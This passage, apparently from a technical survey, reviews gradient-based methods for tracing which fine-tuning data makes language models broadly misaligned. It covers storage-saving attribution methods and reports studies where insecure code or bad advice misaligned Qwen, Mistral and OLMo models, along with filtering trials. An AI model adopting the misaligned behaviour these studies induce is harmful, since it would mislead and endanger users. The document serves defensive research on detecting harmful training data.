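The first term is the ordinary dot product. The sum removes part of the match along each of the r directions. It removes nearly all of the match along direction j when σ_j² is much larger than the damping λ, and almost none when σ_j² is much smaller.

In the example from the first section, the damped curvatures are 100 and 1, and the query gradient is (1, 1). With a damping of 1, the first direction has σ² = 99 and the second is flat, so only the first direction is needed. Example A, with gradient (3, 1), has a dot product of 4 and scores 4 − 0.99 × 3 = 1.03. Example B, with gradient (0, 2), scores 2. The full matrix gives the same scores.

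For the GPT-2 layer above, keeping 4,096 directions takes about 2.4 GB. The directions that LoRIF leaves out can contain much of the gradients' total squared length. In OLMo-3-7B, the top tenth of the directions account for only 36% to 43% of it. Omitting the others does little harm because each has low curvature, so the exact formula would barely change the match along it.

This truncation is also fairly safe for finding rare harmful data. A direction that only a few insecure-code examples use would have a small σ and probably fall outside the top r. LoRIF would then keep the match along that direction at full strength in the dot product, whereas projecting onto the leading directions would delete it.

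### What LoRIF achieved

Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on GPT-2 small by retraining the model on 100 random halves of a set of 232,585 Wikipedia passages, five times per half. The table gives the storage for training gradients and the time to score 487 queries. EK-FAC stores no training gradients, so its storage figure covers only curvature statistics.

| Method | Storage | Time per batch | LDS |
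|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.058 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoGra | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoGra | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s | 0.139 |
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |

LoRIF used 16.6 GiB and came close to the accuracy LoGra reached with 144 GiB. FactGraSS reached only 0.097 with the same storage. The plain dot product used the same projection as the largest LoGra store but scored low, which shows how much curvature can matter. Paulo and colleagues found a smaller gap on bad-advice data, but they compared curvature with cosine scores.

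Rank-one storage loses accuracy. With the same projection and the same 4,096 curvature directions as the 16.6 GiB store, saving every projected entry raised the LDS from 0.207 to 0.353 but took 2,298 GiB. With 16,384 directions, the uncompressed matrices reached 0.388, about the same as EK-FAC. For GPT-2, a large enough store can almost match streaming. A developer tracing one small fine-tuning set may have room for such a store. At GPT-2's 10 MiB per example, the 5,900 bad-advice examples that Paulo and colleagues study would take about 58 GiB, though a larger model would need more.

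The same pattern appeared in much larger models, though the test was weaker. Retraining them many times was impractical, so Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score. They took the highest-ranked examples for a query, trained the finished model on them for one step, and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. The queries were 1,000 answers that each model had written to prompts from another dataset.

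| Model and method | Storage | Time per batch | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, plain dot product | 1,639 GiB | 781 s | 0.41% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small projection | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large projection | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small projection | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.26% |
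| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large projection | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

All the LoRIF stores in this table use rank one. For a 4,096-by-4,096 OLMo layer, LoGra used 32 dimensions per side and saved 1,024 values. The large LoRIF projection used 256 dimensions per side and saved 512 values. LoRIF scored higher with half as many stored values per layer.

On GPT-2, gradient methods with a higher LDS also had a higher tail-patch score, which supports using tail-patch, the simpler test, on large models. But the tail-patch score covers only the top-ranked examples, 8 for OLMo and 48 for Apertus. It also measures the effect of training on them once more, while a developer wants to know how the model would have behaved without them.

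Li and colleagues tested that directly on a small scale. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages, then retrained it with one passage left out, for each of 50 randomly chosen passages, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for LoGra. On the full dataset, removing the top-ranked 10% for each of ten queries raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by 7.9 with LoRIF and 7.6 with LoGra. That gap is within the margin of error, so a clearly better LDS may make little difference to what a developer achieves by deleting data.

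For OLMo, LoRIF and LoGra also found a safety-related example that text similarity missed. In it, the user asks for a hateful monologue by a character in a fictional future, and the assistant raises concerns, adds a disclaimer and then complies. Both methods ranked this example first for many queries on sensitive but different subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. They do not report retraining the model without the example, so this explanation is untested. The scores also do not correct for gradient size, so the example may rank first for many queries because its gradient is unusually large.

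For OLMo, LoRIF's store with the large projection took 4 hours longer to build than LoGra's but saved 312 seconds per query batch, so it made up the extra build time after about 46 batches. For Apertus, this took 295 batches. A developer who expects to run only a few batches would therefore choose the large projection for its accuracy, since it wouldn't save time overall.

### Storing fewer bits

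Quantization also makes features coarser, by storing each value with fewer bits. *QLESS* (2025) quantizes LESS's features after random projection. When used to select training data, even one-bit features gave results competitive with 16-bit ones. At 8,192 values per example, going from 16 bits to one would shrink the features for Tulu 3 from 15 GB to about 1 GB, but computing them would take as long as before.

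A simple calculation suggests why this works. Suppose the store keeps only the sign of each value while the query keeps full precision. For small cosines and normally distributed values, the ratio of signal to projection error falls to √(2/π), or about 80%, of its original value. Storing 8,192 signs is then about as accurate as storing 5,200 values at 16 bits, and takes a tenth of the space. As with LoRIF, storing many coarse values works better than storing a few exact ones. Data selection is a test that tolerates some error, however, so a developer should compare the two precisions on known harmful examples before deleting the originals.

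### When the model has changed

Stored features describe the model at one checkpoint. They stay up to date if the developer is investigating a finished model, but if training continues, the gradients change and the features may no longer give the right ranking. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly this happens during one training run. A later section on misaligned models covers the harder problem of using features from a different model.

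They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base with an adapter on general instructions and saved a checkpoint every 40 steps. Their candidate pool had 10,000 examples, half grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset and half general instructions from Dolly. They computed LESS features for the whole pool at step 80, then scored them at step 120 against new query gradients from that step. For comparison, they recomputed all the features at step 120. They repeated the experiment with other random seeds, a different candidate pool, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and queries from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

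Across the seven settings, the ranking from the old features had a correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with the recomputed ranking. But its top 1,000 examples, a tenth of the pool, were missing 10% to 22% of those that full recomputation selected. The correlation can still be high because it covers the whole pool, where most examples have clearly different scores, while many examples near the cutoff have similar scores and need only a small change to cross it. A developer who plans to delete the top tenth should therefore not rely on the overall correlation.

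Su and colleagues restore the top of the ranking by recomputing only part of the store:

1. Compute the query gradient at the new checkpoint and score every example with its old feature.
2. Take the 30% of examples with the highest scores.
3. Recompute their features at the new checkpoint, score them again, and save the new features in the store.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the new scores from the old ones, and use it to adjust the scores of the other 70%.

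The last step puts all the scores on the same scale. In all seven settings, this procedure recovered the same top 1,000 examples as full recomputation. Recomputing the top 20% recovered at least 97.1% of them. Refreshing a random 30% of the pool recovered 89% to 92% in the two settings that Su and colleagues report. On one A6000 GPU, computing training gradients took 1,087 seconds instead of 3,936.

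They also prove when the procedure is exact. Suppose an example needs a score of 0.50 to be selected and no adjusted old score is wrong by more than 0.05. An example with an adjusted old score below 0.45 can't reach the cutoff, so refreshing every example at or above 0.45 is enough. The share to refresh must therefore be at least the share to select, plus a margin that depends on how much the scores have changed.

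### A check for unsafe reuse

Each refreshed example has an old and a new score. Su and colleagues check the store by computing the rank correlation between the two, which requires no extra gradients. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with one random seed. The overlap is the share of the correct top 1,000 that each method recovers.

| Features from | Used at | Check | Overlap, old features | Overlap after 30% refresh |
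|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 80 | Step 120 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Step 80 | Step 160 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Step 80 | Step 320 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Step 40 | Step 80 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Step 40 | Step 120 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The training step at which features are computed matters more than their age. Features from step 40 were less accurate after 40 steps than features from step 80 were after 240. In all fourteen intervals that Su and colleagues measured, the check was within 0.07 of the overlap the old features achieved. Whenever the check was above 0.68, a 30% refresh recovered at least 98% of the top examples. In the four cases where it was below 0.65, the refresh recovered 90% to 93%. A cautious threshold of 0.75 would have caught all four, but would lead to some unnecessary recomputation. The overall rank correlation was a much poorer guide, since it was still about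 0.91 when the old features got only 63% of the top examples right.

Repeated refreshes also worked. After a full pass at step 80, Su and colleagues refreshed 30% of the features at steps 160, 240 and 320. The overlap stayed at 98% or above, and they computed an average of 1.9 features per example instead of 4.

All the queries in these experiments concerned capabilities, either math or general knowledge. Nobody has shown that rankings for misalignment are as stable. They may not be, because gradient similarity separated insecure from secure code in Reddy and colleagues' Mistral model only after the model had become misaligned. If the features were stored before then, the top 30% may not include the examples that matter.

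The check could miss this problem because it compares scores only for examples that already ranked highly. Refreshing a random sample as well would help. In one variant, Su and colleagues refresh a random 5% of the features of each age to improve their adjustment of the old scores. A developer could use the same sample to see whether low-ranked examples have risen sharply, and should recompute the whole store if many have.

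### Top scores from a single source

Recovering the same examples as full recomputation is useful only if those examples are a good choice. In all three runs with the math queries and the Dolly pool, the top 1,000 examples were all GSM8K problems, most with prompts of similar length. Training on them gave 26.3% accuracy on the GSM8K test, compared with 38.9% for a random selection from the pool. Freshly computed gradients gave exactly the same selection, so the low accuracy came from how the scores were used, not from the age of the stored features.

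Su and colleagues avoided this by setting quotas. They took half the examples from each source and divided each half equally among four ranges of prompt length. Accuracy rose to 55.3% with fully recomputed features and was 51.0% with a 30% refresh. Retraining on the same selection with a different random seed could change accuracy by up to 8.9 points, so the seed alone might explain this 4.3-point difference.

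Quotas also change which features need refreshing. The top 30% under a math query contains mostly math problems, so refreshing only those examples leaves the Dolly examples with their old features. This recovered only 77% to 94% of the correct selection. Refreshing the top 30% within each combination of source and length recovered 92% to 100% with the same number of gradients.

If the top-ranked examples all come from one source, the ranking may be correct, since one dataset may contain all the harmful examples. But it may also mean that the gradients match the query in format or length. If every top example for a misalignment query is code, the developer should compare insecure code with secure code of similar length before concluding that the vulnerabilities caused the behavior. Stored features make this comparison easy because it needs no new gradients.

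### Predicting the ranking from the text

A developer can avoid computing gradients for most of the data by training a small model to predict the scores. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) compute adapter gradients for a few thousand training examples and queries, and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. They train a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, so that the cosine similarities of its vectors match those of the gradients. After that, scoring a new example requires only one run of the encoder.

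With Qwen3-4B as the target model, an encoder of 68 million parameters was 35 times as fast as LoGra on that model and 18 times as fast as LoGra on a 1.7-billion-parameter stand-in. The time saved made up for the time spent training the encoder after about 7,100 examples compared with running LESS on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and after 25,000 compared with LoGra. The smallest encoder stores 512 values per example.

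In one test resembling the search for harmful fine-tuning data, Kachler and colleagues hid 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 ordinary conversations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. On the first of two such sets, their encoder reached 0.646 and LESS reached 0.659. The encoder took 126 seconds plus 247 for setup, compared with 4,801 for LESS. Without training on gradients, the same encoder reached 0.544, so much of its success came from recognizing toxic text. Insecure code and bad advice with a harmless tone would be harder to recognize this way.

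The encoder also fails on unfamiliar data. After it was trained on Dolly examples, its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the gradient ranking on other Dolly examples, but only 0.06 on web text. This is a serious problem when harmful examples are rare. If 6,000 insecure-code examples are mixed into Tulu 3, a random sample of 3,000 training examples would contain about 19 of them, which may be too few for the encoder to learn how their gradients differ from those of ordinary code.

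## What rank-one adapters reveal about the losses

Fine-tuning a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix is enough to make a language model broadly misaligned. If so few parameters can carry the behavior, a small part of the gradient may be enough to trace it. But that part is easy to leave out or obscure with noise. Which of these matters more depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

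### Misalignment at rank one

Turner and colleagues (2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported the result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 transformer blocks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust that result is. They fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, using one rank-one adapter in some runs and rank-32 adapters throughout the model in others. They then sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Both kinds of adapter made the model misaligned.

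Turner and colleagues observed that the adapter's vectors change direction abruptly at about the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn near step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they trained the model on safe advice and then on bad advice again. A developer therefore has to choose a checkpoint for attribution by testing the model's behavior, not by watching the adapter's vectors.

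The model also seemed to recover after about 40 examples of safe advice and to resist bad advice from then on, but the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the model again. Differences in length can also distort gradient scores.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how misalignment changes with rank. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 6,000 insecure-code examples, with adapters on every linear layer, so their rank-one model had hundreds of rank-one adapters.

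| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 93% |

Misalignment was highest at rank one and nearly disappeared at rank 64, although the rank-64 model wrote the most insecure code. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and results can vary considerably between runs. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the rank-32 model with five random seeds, one run produced no more misalignment than training on secure code. The rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss, so the trend may reflect how far an adapter trains as well as its rank. In the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, training on insecure code caused at most about 2% misalignment at any rank.

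These results matter for methods like LESS, which compute gradients from a stand-in adapter. Raising the rank keeps more of the full gradient but changes what the stand-in model learns. A developer who raises the rank as a precaution could end up with a stand-in that has learned to write insecure code but is not misaligned.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to fine-tuning that limits how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones, and the model learned to give the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They argue that models normally learn broad misalignment because it reaches a lower loss and is more stable. The same training examples can therefore lead to either outcome, and an adapter that has learned only to give the bad advice may not cover the directions that matter for broad misalignment.

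### What the gradient of a rank-one adapter contains

Call the adapter's column vector b and its row vector a. For an example with layer inputs x_t and output gradients δ_t, whose full gradient is G, the general adapter formulas become

gradient for b = s G aᵀ = s Σ_t (a · x_t) δ_t

gradient for a = s bᵀ G = s Σ_t (b · δ_t) x_tᵀ

The number a · x_t measures how strongly token t activates the adapter, and b is the direction that the adapter adds to the layer's output. The gradient for b therefore sums the output changes that would lower the example's loss at the tokens where the adapter is active. The gradient for a sums the inputs of the tokens where more or less output along b would lower the loss, so it describes when the adapter should be more or less active.

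Suppose the adapter sits on the down-projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward layer, in one block of Qwen2.5-14B. This matrix has 13,824 inputs and 5,120 outputs, so G has 70.8 million entries and the adapter gradient has 18,944. At two bytes per value, the adapter gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 take up about 36 GB. This is small enough to store without random projection, so the scores have no projection error.

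A rank-one adapter on each of the seven matrices in all 48 blocks would give 4.3 million values per example and 8.1 TB for Tulu 3, so most developers would still want to compress the gradients.

The gradients for b and a share one number, because b · (gradient for b) and a · (gradient for a) both equal s bᵀGaᵀ. The developer can test the code by comparing these two products for each example. If they ever differ by more than rounding error, the code has probably mixed up examples or used vectors from the wrong checkpoint.

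Two examples with the same Gaᵀ and bᵀG get identical features, however much the rest of their gradients differ. If the developer trained only this adapter, treating the two examples as identical is correct for a single training step, because both would change the model in the same way. That setting is the best case for tracing misalignment with few parameters.

The hidden entries can still matter later in training. In the earlier example of a two-input, two-output layer, where a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1)ᵀ, the top right entry of G is hidden. If training then turns a to (0.8, 0.6), the first entry of Gaᵀ becomes 0.8 times the top left entry of G plus 0.6 times the top right one, so two examples that looked identical can now differ. Rao and colleagues found that the direction of change in a and b kept shifting throughout training, which gives a developer with a rank-one adapter good reason to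 combine several checkpoints, although each takes another 36 GB.

### Balancing the two vectors

As with any adapter, multiplying b by a constant and dividing a by the same constant leaves the model unchanged but can change the scores. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that when a method ranks a model's components by gradient size, suitable rescaling of each component can produce any ranking without changing the model's outputs. In one test, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but pruning them by gradient size left one with 95% accuracy and the other with 51%.

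Rankings of training examples are less flexible because every example goes through the same rescaling, but they can still change. Suppose example 1's dot products with the query are 3 in the gradient for b and 1 in the gradient for a, while example 2's are 1 and 2. Example 1 ranks higher, with a total of 4 to example 2's 3. Doubling b and halving a divides the first dot product by four and multiplies the second by four. Example 2 then ranks higher, by 8.25 to 4.75.

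This matters in practice because b starts at zero. If b is still a tenth as long as a when training ends, the gradient for a has only about a hundredth of the weight in the dot product. The score then depends very little on the inputs that would switch the adapter on.

For plain gradient descent, that imbalance would be right because it reflects how far training moves each vector. But the Adam optimizer rescales the updates, so the raw gradients no longer show how far each vector would move. If the developer recovered a and b by decomposing a merged model, the split of scale between them is arbitrary anyway.

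The simplest remedy is to divide the gradient for b by the length of a, and the gradient for a by the length of b, so that the result no longer depends on the split. Kim similarly balances paired matrices before measuring their gradients, and this restored identical decisions in every test. None of these tests scored training examples, so whether balancing improves attribution is an open question. A developer who stores the two gradients separately can try attribution with and without balancing.

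### Trained and untrained adapters

In a trained adapter, a and b reflect what the model learned. In an untrained adapter, b is still zero, so only Gaᵀ remains, and it depends on a single random direction.

This is far too little to compare the inputs of two examples. For a single token in each example, the dot product of the features is

s² (a · x)(a · x′)(δ · δ′)

The first two factors in parentheses estimate the similarity of the inputs from a one-dimensional random projection. If the inputs have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and the entries of a have variance 1, the estimate is 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1.12, so it will often have the wrong sign. Cosine scoring doesn't help, because it reduces the comparison of inputs to a plus or minus sign.

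A higher rank reduces this error because an untrained adapter of rank r averages r such estimates. The success of a trained rank-one adapter shows that one direction can be enough when training chooses it well, so it doesn't support computing features with an untrained rank-one adapter. Even after training, the vector a may keep much of its random starting value. A developer can check this by comparing the initial and trained values, if the training code saved the initial adapter.

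### A signal in one matrix out of 336

A developer who scores examples with the gradients of the whole model may miss harmful ones if the behavior depends on one matrix. The adapters in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cover seven matrices in each of 48 blocks, or 336 in total. Suppose each matrix accounts for an equal share of every gradient's squared length, and a harmful example's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the query's in one matrix and zero in the others. Its cosine over the whole gradient is then 0.3/336, or about 0.0009.

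With 256 projected values per matrix, the total projection error has a standard deviation of 0.0034, nearly four times the signal. But in the one relevant matrix, the cosine is still 0.3 with an error of 0.065, so the signal is easy to detect there. The compressed features still contain the signal, but summing across matrices makes it smaller than the error.

More dimensions would not solve this, because real examples also match the query by chance in other matrices, through shared vocabulary or format. If those cosines vary independently by 0.05 from matrix to matrix, their combined variation is 0.0027, three times the signal, even with exact gradients. This is another reason to keep each matrix's features separate and choose among them with a pilot study.

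*First is Not Really Better Than Last* tests voting as an alternative to averaging scores across layers. Each layer's ranking determines its votes, which go to the examples ranked least helpful. On Mistral 7B, voting was generally better than averaging at finding mislabeled training examples with plain dot products and DataInf, but worse with cosine scores. Voting prevents a layer with large gradients from dominating, but a signal in only one of 336 matrices would still be outvoted by the others.

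A developer who trained only one adapter can largely avoid this problem. The other 335 matrices also have gradients, but training never changed them, so there is no reason to include them. A developer who trained all the weights can't exclude matrices on this basis, and the relevant part of the gradient may or may not be concentrated in a few of them.

### Whether the last blocks can register a change in the middle

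Reddy and colleagues save computation by differentiating only the last four blocks. If a rank-one adapter in block 24 of 48 carries the misalignment, their method would leave out the only parameters that training changed. It could still detect the behavior indirectly, because the adapter's output becomes part of the later blocks' inputs, which enter those blocks' gradients.

Suppose a training example and a harmful answer produce unrelated inputs to a late layer, each of length 1, and the adapter adds the same component of length 0.3 to both. The cosine between the inputs rises from 0 to 0.08. If the output gradients also match, some of this similarity contributes to the score. The original model has no adapter, so its inputs lack this shared component.

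Reddy and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their scores separated insecure from secure code better after misalignment than before. The improvement was clear in Mistral but slight in Qwen, where the AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.604. But these results can't settle the question. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Betley and colleagues trained the Qwen model with adapters on all its linear layers, so its last four blocks had changed as well.

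The formulas also imply that the last blocks would probably miss training examples that do not activate the adapter but whose loss would fall if they did. The inputs of such an example to the late blocks contain no shared component. But its gradient for a can still match the query strongly, because b · δ_t measures the benefit of adding output along b in block 24. Computing δ_t there requires going backward through all the later blocks, which the shortcut avoids. Such examples may be important early in training, when the model is starting to learn the behavior.

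All of this is inferred from the formulas, and no published experiment has tested it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on mislabeled examples in text classification. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* reports only weak correlations between the scores from early, middle and late layers. On Mistral 7B, DataInf scores from layers 8 to 15 won 71% of comparisons with other configurations, against 51% for layers 16 to 23. On the smaller RoBERTa-large, the last layers did best. A late-layer score is therefore a poor substitute for a middle-layer one unless a pilot study shows that they agree for the behavior being traced.

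Backpropagating to block 24 covers half of the network, compared with a twelfth for the last four blocks. A developer who knows that the trained adapter is at block 24 can reach it with a moderate amount of computation.

### Full fine-tuning may use other directions

One adapter is enough to cause misalignment, but full fine-tuning may use different directions. Suppose a model's behavior depends equally on two parameters, so the query gradient is (1, 1). Training either parameter alone could produce the behavior. If example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 1), both contribute equally when the developer trains both parameters. Scores based on the first parameter alone would give A all the credit and B none.

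Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method can determine whether misalignment appears. When they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with rank-32 adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The relative difference was much smaller for bad medical advice, at 25% with adapters and 22% with full fine-tuning.

They also measured how much the weights moved along a direction associated with misalignment, which they computed as the difference between the model's average internal activations on misaligned and aligned answers. After training on insecure code, the adapters' weight changes lay along this direction 3.7 times as much as random changes would, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the contrast disappeared when they built the direction from separate data, which weakens the evidence. The fully fine-tuned model was also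 barely misaligned, so the comparison doesn't show which directions the weights move in when full fine-tuning does cause misalignment.

Their experiments with bad medical advice address that case more directly. Removing the misalignment direction from the activations of a fully fine-tuned model cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so the direction clearly contributed to them. Removing the direction found with insecure code did not have this effect. When they steered the model away from the misalignment direction during training, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a 7-billion-parameter model from about 24% to 50%. Full fine-tuning can evidently produce misalignment in other ways when one is blocked.

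The directions also differed between datasets. After a correction for the general shape of the activations, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27. The other pairs among insecure code and the medical, financial and sports advice had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated runs on the same insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

These directions are in activations, not gradients, so they do not directly show how much a gradient score would lose. But they make it risky to use a separately trained rank-one adapter to trace misalignment in a fully fine-tuned model, especially if the adapter was trained on different data, because the adapter could produce misalignment through a different mechanism from the model's. Projecting the gradients of all the model's weight matrices is safer, because a random projection does not favor any particular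 mechanism.

### An experiment to compare ranks

Nobody appears to have used retraining to compare attribution at different ranks. Kwon and colleagues come closest, but their tests of DataInf compared each approximation with the exact influence at the same rank. Those tests don't show whether exact scores at rank one predict the effects of removing data better than those at rank four. They also searched for mislabeled examples at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found a similar ordering of methods at each. Paulo and colleagues did retrain misaligned models on filtered data, but only at rank 32.

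A direct test has to vary two things separately: how the developer trains the model, and which gradients produce the scores. It could use the bad-advice data and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune one model in four ways: with a single rank-one adapter in a middle block, with rank-one adapters on all linear layers, with rank-32 adapters on all linear layers, and with all the weights. Adjust the learning rates so that the misalignment rates are similar, and train several random seeds of each.
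2. Sample answers from each model and compute its query gradient.
3. Score the training examples for each model in several ways: with the gradients of the parameters that training changed, with a rank-one adapter in the middle block, with the last four blocks, and with projected gradients of all the weight matrices. Where a model has no such adapter, decompose its weight change in that matrix and keep the largest component.
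4. Retrain each model in its original way on about 100 random halves of the data, and compute the LDS of each set of scores.

The measure of misalignment needs to be precise. If a model gives 40% misaligned answers, a sample of 440 answers has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, which could hide the differences between random halves. The probability that each retrained model assigns to a fixed set of harmful answers, relative to harmless answers to the same questions, would probably be less noisy.

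The fully fine-tuned model provides the most informative comparison. If rank-one scores predict the effects of retraining that model about as well as projected full gradients do, a developer could safely trace misalignment with a few gigabytes of features. If the scores work only for the model trained with a single rank-one adapter, we learn little from that adapter's small size about how to trace misalignment in other models. The single-adapter model would also show whether gradients from the last four blocks can be used to detect a change outside those blocks, since the experiment places the change in a known block.

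## Trials on data that makes models misaligned

Nobody has run that experiment, but five studies from 2026 used gradients to trace unwanted behavior to training data and then retrained models on filtered data. They took different shortcuts, and their results conflict on whether gradients find the responsible examples better than simpler methods.

### Removing bad advice and retraining

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A judge model rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers to the test questions as aligned before the fine-tuning, and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

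They computed gradients only for the trained rank-32 adapters, projected each module's gradient to 256 values, and took the cosine similarity with the query at the last checkpoint. They also computed EK-FAC scores for comparison. To test a ranking, they removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model 12 times, once for each combination of four random initializations and three data orders. The table includes WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts and responses as harmful or safe.

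| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores can therefore distinguish between examples that are all harmful. But removing the top fifth lowered misalignment by only 5 points, so a developer with a dataset like this could not repair the model by deleting the highest-ranked examples. The remaining examples are enough to misalign it. Even fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

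Misalignment ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 295 examples Paulo and colleagues used. Training on 1% of the data (59 examples) had little effect, but at a batch size of 16 this allowed only four updates, all during the learning rate's ten-step warmup. When they repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% restored most of the misalignment and the bottom 1% caused hardly any.

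To check whether the ranking was meaningful in the middle as well as at both ends, they divided it into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment fell fairly steadily from the top group to the bottom one, from about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random tenth of the data to about 20 points below it. Ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no such effect.

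The highest-ranked examples tend to be absurd. One tells a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A typical low-ranked example recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. A judge model's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. Part of the difference between high- and low-ranked examples is how well the model learns to give bad advice from them. After training on the least influential fifth of the data, the model gave bad answers to just under 80% of career questions, compared with about 95% after training on all of it.

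EK-FAC produced only slightly larger effects than cosine scores, and the same was true for bad automotive and educational advice.

### Classifiers and judges

WildGuard rated every bad-advice example as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. They then tried a dataset of half good and half bad advice, which is easier for a classifier. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth ranked highest by WildGuard.

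This is partly because removing a fifth of the dataset removes less than half of the bad advice. Even a perfect classifier would leave 37.5% bad advice in the remaining data. About 96% of the examples that EK-FAC removed were bad advice, which left 38.5%. Since these amounts are nearly equal, it matters more which bad examples were removed, and EK-FAC removed more influential ones.

Removing more examples favors the classifier. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and used each method to remove 6,000 examples. Their LLM judge was a general-purpose model that read each example and rated how much it might encourage the behavior. The probe and the activation method compare a model's internal activations instead of its gradients.

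| Method | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, about one standard error with 800 answers per model. It also did worse than the activation method despite removing more of the financial advice, so the examples it missed may have been unusually influential. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite. Rosser and Lee report no repeated runs, so some of the difference between methods could come from the random seed.

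If a judge can recognize the harmful examples, a developer should remove them all and has little need for gradients. Gradients are more useful when every example looks equally harmful or equally harmless. Quirke and colleagues mention an earlier trial by EleutherAI in which filtering by gradients reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering by WildGuard, and sometimes more.

### Separating insecure from secure code

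Insecure code is a harder case because it closely resembles ordinary code. Reddy and colleagues scored the 6,000 insecure examples from the original experiments and 6,000 matched secure ones. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, differentiates only the last four blocks, uses LoRIF's rank-one storage to keep 64 values per layer, and leaves out curvature.

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the AUC from 0.431 to 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but only from 0.552 to 0.604 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. If the misaligned models' scores for insecure and secure examples follow normal distributions with the same spread, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the 12,000 examples would delete about 2,200 insecure and 200 secure examples for Mistral. For Qwen, it would delete about 1,500 insecure and 900 secure ones, so the Qwen scores would be a poor basis for deleting data.

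Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears in the gradients only once a model has become misaligned. The Mistral result supports this, but the Qwen result adds little support. They also tested smaller Qwen coding models that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, so the 14-billion-parameter model, which was not misaligned, did nearly as well as the misaligned 32-billion-parameter model.

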